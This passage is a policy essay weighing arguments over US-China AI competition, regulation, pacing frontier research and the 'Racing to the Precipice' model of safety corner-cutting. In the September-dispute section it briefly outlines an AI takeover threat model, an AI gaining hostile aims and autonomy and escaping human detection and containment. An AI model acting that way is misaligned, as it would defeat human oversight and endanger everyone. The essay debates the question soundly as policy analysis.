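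Obstacles to building data centres are the most direct threat to the American lead, because the United States is furthest ahead in computing power. At the April roundtable, Atkinson's first example of why the lead is insecure was the growing opposition to new sites. He pointed out that all the leading developers had promised that their demand would not raise consumers' electricity prices. Residents may doubt that promise, because keeping it depends on utilities and regulators as well as developers. Atkinson did not say how many projects the opposition had stopped. Local disputes over electricity or land have little to do with AI safety, and repealing every safety rule would not settle them.

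### What China requires of its own developers

China also regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the United States. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data and respect intellectual property. Their services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms national unity. When a provider finds illegal content, it has to stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

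A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. In practice, that includes the main public chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies preparing for the review should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that the model gives acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material visibly and in the file's metadata.

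Chinese chatbots face government review before release, which California does not require, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Rules on testing and release evidently need not stop a country from keeping up. But the Chinese rules are mainly meant to control what the public reads. They do not limit how large a model a company may train, and they exempt research that it does not offer to the public, so a developer can run its most ambitious experiments before facing the censors.

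Atkinson's claim that China does not slow down is therefore more accurate for frontier research than for AI services released to the public. It is a fair argument against an American pause on research, but a poor one against review before release, because China requires such review itself.

### The September dispute over pacing

The argument became urgent in September 2026, when leading AI developers began calling for a slower pace. Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published on 16 September by the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, describes how the dispute began. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building advanced AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10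 percent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier", which means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy existing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support for slowing frontier development.

Castro replied that nobody has an empirical basis for the 10 percent figure. No AI system has ever become a self-improving agent with its own goal of eliminating humans, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. He argued that extinction would require AI to become vastly more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People would also have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would then have to overcome every remaining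 obstacle. He compared the warnings to earlier fears that tiny self-replicating machines would consume the world or that a particle collider would create a black hole.

He is right that the 10 percent is a judgement and not a measurement, but so is any much lower figure. A chain of five conditions need not have a tiny probability. If each step had a 30 percent chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 0.2 percent. At 60 percent a step it would be about 8 percent, and at 80 percent about 33 percent. The dispute is about the individual steps, and Castro himself says that researchers have demonstrated pieces of the chain in controlled settings.

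Castro argues, more practically, that better AI could help researchers find software flaws, test safeguards and understand how models work, so slowing progress could delay the tools that make AI safer. This is a strong argument against banning the use of AI, but a weaker one against pacing, which would let researchers keep using the models they have. Castro would need to show that safety work depends on having the next model soon, and that the new model would improve safety more than it would harm it.

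President Trump objected that any slowing of AI would harm the United States and give China an edge, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on 21 September. The report also summarises an opposing analysis, according to which regulation would make the country safer and slow China as well, because Chinese progress is closely tied to American progress. Neither Trump's answer to Amodei nor Castro's resolves the other's concern. Pacing might do little harm even if Castro is right that extinction is unlikely, and it might still be justified if Trump is right that it would help China.

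By November, Castro was presenting the choice to Congress as one between two coalitions. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he contrasts an alliance of progressives and populists who want to constrain the pace of AI with one of pragmatists who want to strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. This division largely leaves out people who want both to pace frontier research and to speed up adoption, although the two are compatible.

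If the United States and China slowed AI development equally and could check each other's compliance, the American lead would survive. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, and an agreement to slow down was unlikely but possible. Without such an agreement, the question is how much the United States can slow down by itself without losing its lead.

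### Can the United States afford to go slower?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in October 2026 that the United States could accept considerable limits on AI development without losing its lead to China. The argument rests on an estimate that the United States has roughly nine times as much compute as China. At that ratio, American developers could use only a third of their compute for frontier research and still have three times as much for it as China would have if it used all of its own.

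It is less clear how much the United States could slow down before China began to gain on it. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, a ninefold advantage in compute would let the United States slow to one-ninth of its full speed. But extra compute probably brings diminishing returns. If speed rose with the square root of compute, the United States would be only three times as fast as China and could slow to a third of its full speed. If speed rose with the fourth root, the United States would be about 1.7 times as fast and could slow to about 58 percent.

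Chinese developers have kept up in recent years with much less compute, which complicates the calculation. If they manage it by following American work, a slower American frontier would slow them too, and pacing would reduce the American lead even less than the compute figures suggest. If compute matters less than most people think, China could catch up soon after the United States slowed down. Forethought's conclusion is much more likely to hold if Chinese progress depends on American progress, which the nine-to-one ratio cannot establish.

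The American advantage in compute also has to last and be usable. Smuggled chips or better Chinese ones would reduce it, and stealing a finished model would let China skip much of the work. American compute is divided among rival companies that also need it to serve customers, whereas Beijing could try to concentrate Chinese compute on one project. The advantage also depends on building data centres, so supporters of pacing have a reason to share Atkinson's concern about local opposition to such projects.

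Even if Forethought is right, its argument addresses only part of Atkinson's case. A country can have the best models and still use AI less than its rival does. Pacing need not reduce adoption, and could increase it a little if companies moved spare compute from research to serving customers. But a compute advantage does not give a hospital or a factory a reason to adopt AI, or ease people's fears of losing their jobs.

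It does even less for manufacturing. In an article of 22 October, summarised on his ITIF page, Atkinson observes that AI investment is booming while American manufacturing output is stagnant, and he calls for industrial policy to revive it. A country with nine times its rival's compute could still depend on that rival for batteries, magnets and the ingredients of medicines, however fast its AI companies worked.

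## Objections to calling AI a race

In April 2026 Atkinson told the House roundtable what would follow if China "wins the AI race". Many researchers think that phrase is misleading. Some think AI has no finish line, and some think China is not running the race that Americans describe. Others object that race talk helps companies avoid regulation, or that racing makes a disaster more likely for everyone. Nearly all of them are responding to American politicians and AI companies. Only the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, cites Atkinson, in a footnote to a 2023 paper. The rest criticise race framing in general, so their objections apply to him only where he shares the view they criticise.

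### A contest without a finish line

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, testified to a different House committee on the day of Atkinson's roundtable. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) wrote that China is running "several different AI races". Its developers are trying to get more out of limited computing power, spread their models as widely as possible, and build AI into cars, robots and other machines. The government is also pushing for self-sufficiency in chips.

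The leading American developers concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and they spend heavily to reach it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years, so the four American companies each planned to spend, on average, about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

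In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in software and China to innovate faster in "physical AI". China makes most of the parts robots need and has factories where they can work. Robots in use also produce data for training new ones.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doesn't see a finish line either. In *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he says AI developers may be doing something like building ever faster cars, when most drivers gain nothing from a car that does 500 miles an hour instead of 100. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. He also thinks the US and China will each copy much of what the other discovers.

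Atkinson would accept much of this, since he too stresses industrial use and warns against relying on AI alone. But he could also draw on his economics to reply that a contest can have losers even if it never ends. Boeing and COMAC, for example, will never reach a finish line, but one could still drive the other out of business.

The reply works less well for AI. Furman points out that people can switch easily between chatbots and don't need to use the same one as their friends. A developer that falls behind can therefore win customers back with a better model if investors keep funding it until then, whereas an aircraft maker that loses an airline may wait decades for another chance.

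The case for lasting advantage is stronger in industry. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models reinforce China's industrial dominance. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users, and developers had already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Together with Chan's point about robots, this suggests how a country could build first-rate factories without having the best models. A lasting advantage is still a forecast, since China's competitors can download Qwen too.

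If use matters more than having the best model, public trust matters too. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a Stimson Center article, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States and other Western democracies. They call for independent testing, transparent rules and help for workers, arguing that people won't adopt a technology they consider unsafe. Atkinson disagrees because he thinks regulation results from fear and doesn't reduce it.

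The survey cannot settle that disagreement. China has both strict AI rules and high trust, which seems to support Klaassen and McDonald, but they attribute the trust mainly to decades in which new technology improved daily life. Showing that safety rules increase adoption would require comparing similar places or industries with and without such rules.

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told Congress that there were two AI races. He said America should try to win the first, for commercial, military and political advantage, but that the second, towards superintelligence, "cannot be won – only survived". For the second he suggested a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify that the other was complying. Atkinson's evidence about subsidies, market share and research budgets concerns the first race, so a person could accept all of it and still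 want a treaty on superintelligence.

### Is China running the same race?

Much of the anxiety in Washington comes from the idea that the first country to build AGI will use it to make better and better AI, until nobody can catch up. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who spent most of the past two decades working in China, thinks few people in China share that idea. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says that China wants "good enough" AI in as many industries as possible, and that only one or two of its developers are pursuing AGI.

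Graylin's best evidence concerns Nvidia's H200 chip, which the Trump administration offered to sell to China. He estimates that it performs about twice as well as Huawei's chips. He argues that a country in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought as many as it could, but China declined because it wanted customers for its own chipmakers. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar account in November 2026, reporting "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to develop its own chips.

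Chinese policy documents fit this account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Beijing has also not moved to concentrate the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

Some evidence supports calling AI a race, including Xi's prediction of "unprecedentedly fierce" competition, which Atkinson quotes. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to lead the world by 2030, and its latest five-year plan promises to explore ways of developing general AI. R. David Edelman of MIT, who appeared on the podcast with Chan, rejects describing AI as a race but thinks the idea is more "baked into" politics in China than in America. Chan himself, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, calls the rivalry a race "between nations over global power and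 influence".

These statements can be reconciled, because Xi was talking about technology in general, and a government can want to lead the world's industries without betting on AGI. Atkinson describes a contest for industrial leadership. Graylin says that regulators made Chinese data centres buy some of their chips from domestic firms, which gave those firms the revenue to improve. This is innovation mercantilism, so Graylin's best evidence against a race to AGI is also good evidence for Atkinson's account of Chinese policy.

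Atkinson's argument about regulation is weaker if Beijing is not racing towards AGI, because a modest slowdown at the American frontier is then less likely to make the United States lose its lead. Atkinson could answer that governments change their minds, and that a Chinese company might take the lead without any national plan. DeepSeek, a small offshoot of a hedge fund, surprised both the Chinese and American governments. These possibilities are a good reason to keep watching China, but they hardly justify rejecting every safety rule now.

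Some critics go further and warn that talking about a race could start one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who wrote a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the AI race, calls the supposed race to decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Liu and Widder describe how this might happen in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026). The United States restricted chip exports, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China. DeepSeek built an impressive model with it, and American officials cited that success as a reason for more restrictions.

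American policy does seem to have sped up China's chip industry. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by 2025 domestic suppliers had nearly 41 percent, according to Chan's testimony. However, China's biggest chipmakers date from the 1990s and 2000, and the country adopted a plan for leadership in semiconductors in 2014, years before the American controls. The controls probably made Beijing spend more and move faster toward a goal it already had.

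### Who gains from race talk?

The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argued early on that companies use the race to escape regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google argued that new antitrust bills would endanger national security. A dozen former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to groups that had links to large technology companies or received money from them.

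AI Now mentions Atkinson in connection with antitrust. It says that one argument against breaking up American firms "exploits the bipartisan concern about Chinese economic dominance", and the footnote lists three of his works, one written with Ian Clay. The paper doesn't discuss their contents. It does note, against that argument, that Beijing was then taking tougher antitrust action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

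Transformer describes the same tactic in debates over AI safety. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited the contest to argue for measures ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

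These examples show that companies find the argument useful, which doesn't make it false. On Atkinson's premises, a rule that reduces an American company's sales also reduces its research, so it can hurt both the company and the country. But the same reasoning applies to any cost to a large firm, whether a safety test or a minor fine. The argument therefore depends on how much a rule would slow the company down, which lobbyists rarely estimate.

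ITIF takes money from many companies with a stake in the outcome. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list also includes Boeing, several foundations and one anonymous donor. It doesn't give individual amounts, so it doesn't show how much of ITIF's budget comes from AI companies.

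ITIF's donors do not all want the same policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia has campaigned against them. Anthropic's chief executive proposed pacing in September, and ITIF's president wrote against it within days. Companies may also give to ITIF because they already agree with it, so their donations may not have influenced its opinions.

A rule that requires safety testing will slow research by the same amount no matter who pays the person estimating the delay, and readers can check the estimate's premises and arithmetic. Funding matters more when they have to trust an author's judgement, as they do with ITIF's 2024 ranking of Chinese industries, which relied heavily on anonymous interviews. Funding may also influence which subjects a think tank studies. The same caution applies to critics such as Transformer, which discloses that its main funder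 is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that has close links to Anthropic.

### When racing makes disaster more likely

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the most serious objection mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

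A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. To win, the follower must set its safety level more than *d* below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the follower would gain nothing by going that low. That level is *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

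| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the row for an enmity of 0.5, a follower that lets the leader win has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2. To win, it would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, for a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 1. That expected value is also 0.2 at best, so the follower has no reason to cut corners. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting corners.

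Adding teams can increase the danger, and surprisingly, so can giving them more information about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. When both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages about 67 percent, because teams that know they are almost level abandon nearly all their precautions.

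Atkinson thinks a Chinese victory would be very bad for the United States, which counts as high enmity in this model. Anyone who agrees and also believes AI could cause a catastrophe has particular reason to fear a race. But Atkinson regards fears of an AI catastrophe as panic, and the model assumes that an AI built without precautions will certainly cause a disaster. The percentages in the table mean very little to a reader who rejects that assumption.

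Racing would still be a problem if the danger were smaller. Suppose an AI built without any precautions had only a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower would accept that risk and drop all its precautions to avoid losing half the prize. The leader could then maintain a safety level of only about 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 8 percent. If the chance of disaster without precautions were one in a million, the race would be harmless. The disagreement with Atkinson is therefore mostly about how dangerous careless development would be, which is an input to the model.

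Someone with Atkinson's priorities could also use the model to argue for a bigger American lead. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 lets the leader take every precaution and still win. But an American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. A long lead over China gives OpenAI little time for extra safety work if Anthropic is a few weeks behind, unless the companies agree to slow down or the government makes them.

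The model also assumes there will be a winner, which is hard to reconcile with Furman's view that there is no finish line. Critics who make both objections need a distinction like Beall's, in which the commercial contest continues indefinitely but the contest to build superintelligence could end suddenly.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both texts. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News'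 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that Bessent expected the two sides to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

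After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He was vague about the agreement's scope, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major operations, which would cover much less. AsiaOne reported that in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

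Transformer had warned that race talk was undermining international cooperation, and it may well make cooperation harder. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that Washington's stated aim of "global dominance" in AI hurt people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But an administration that talks constantly about AI supremacy reached these agreements, so rivalry doesn't rule out cooperation where both sides expect to benefit.

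An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other. Edelman worries that an AI-equipped weapon might shoot down a plane and nobody would be able to explain why before the other side retaliated. Graylin worries that one government might mistake a terrorist's cyberattack for the other's. In either case, a quick call could prevent a war without either country giving up any technological advantage.

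Exchanging test methods could also help by making precautions less burdensome. However, the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that both countries might take more risks if the talks revealed exactly how close their models were. Pacing would be far harder to agree on, since each government would have to hold back its own developers and trust, or verify, that the other was doing the same. Atkinson can welcome a hotline without changing his mind about China. American leaders had one with Moscow throughout the later Cold War and continued to compete.
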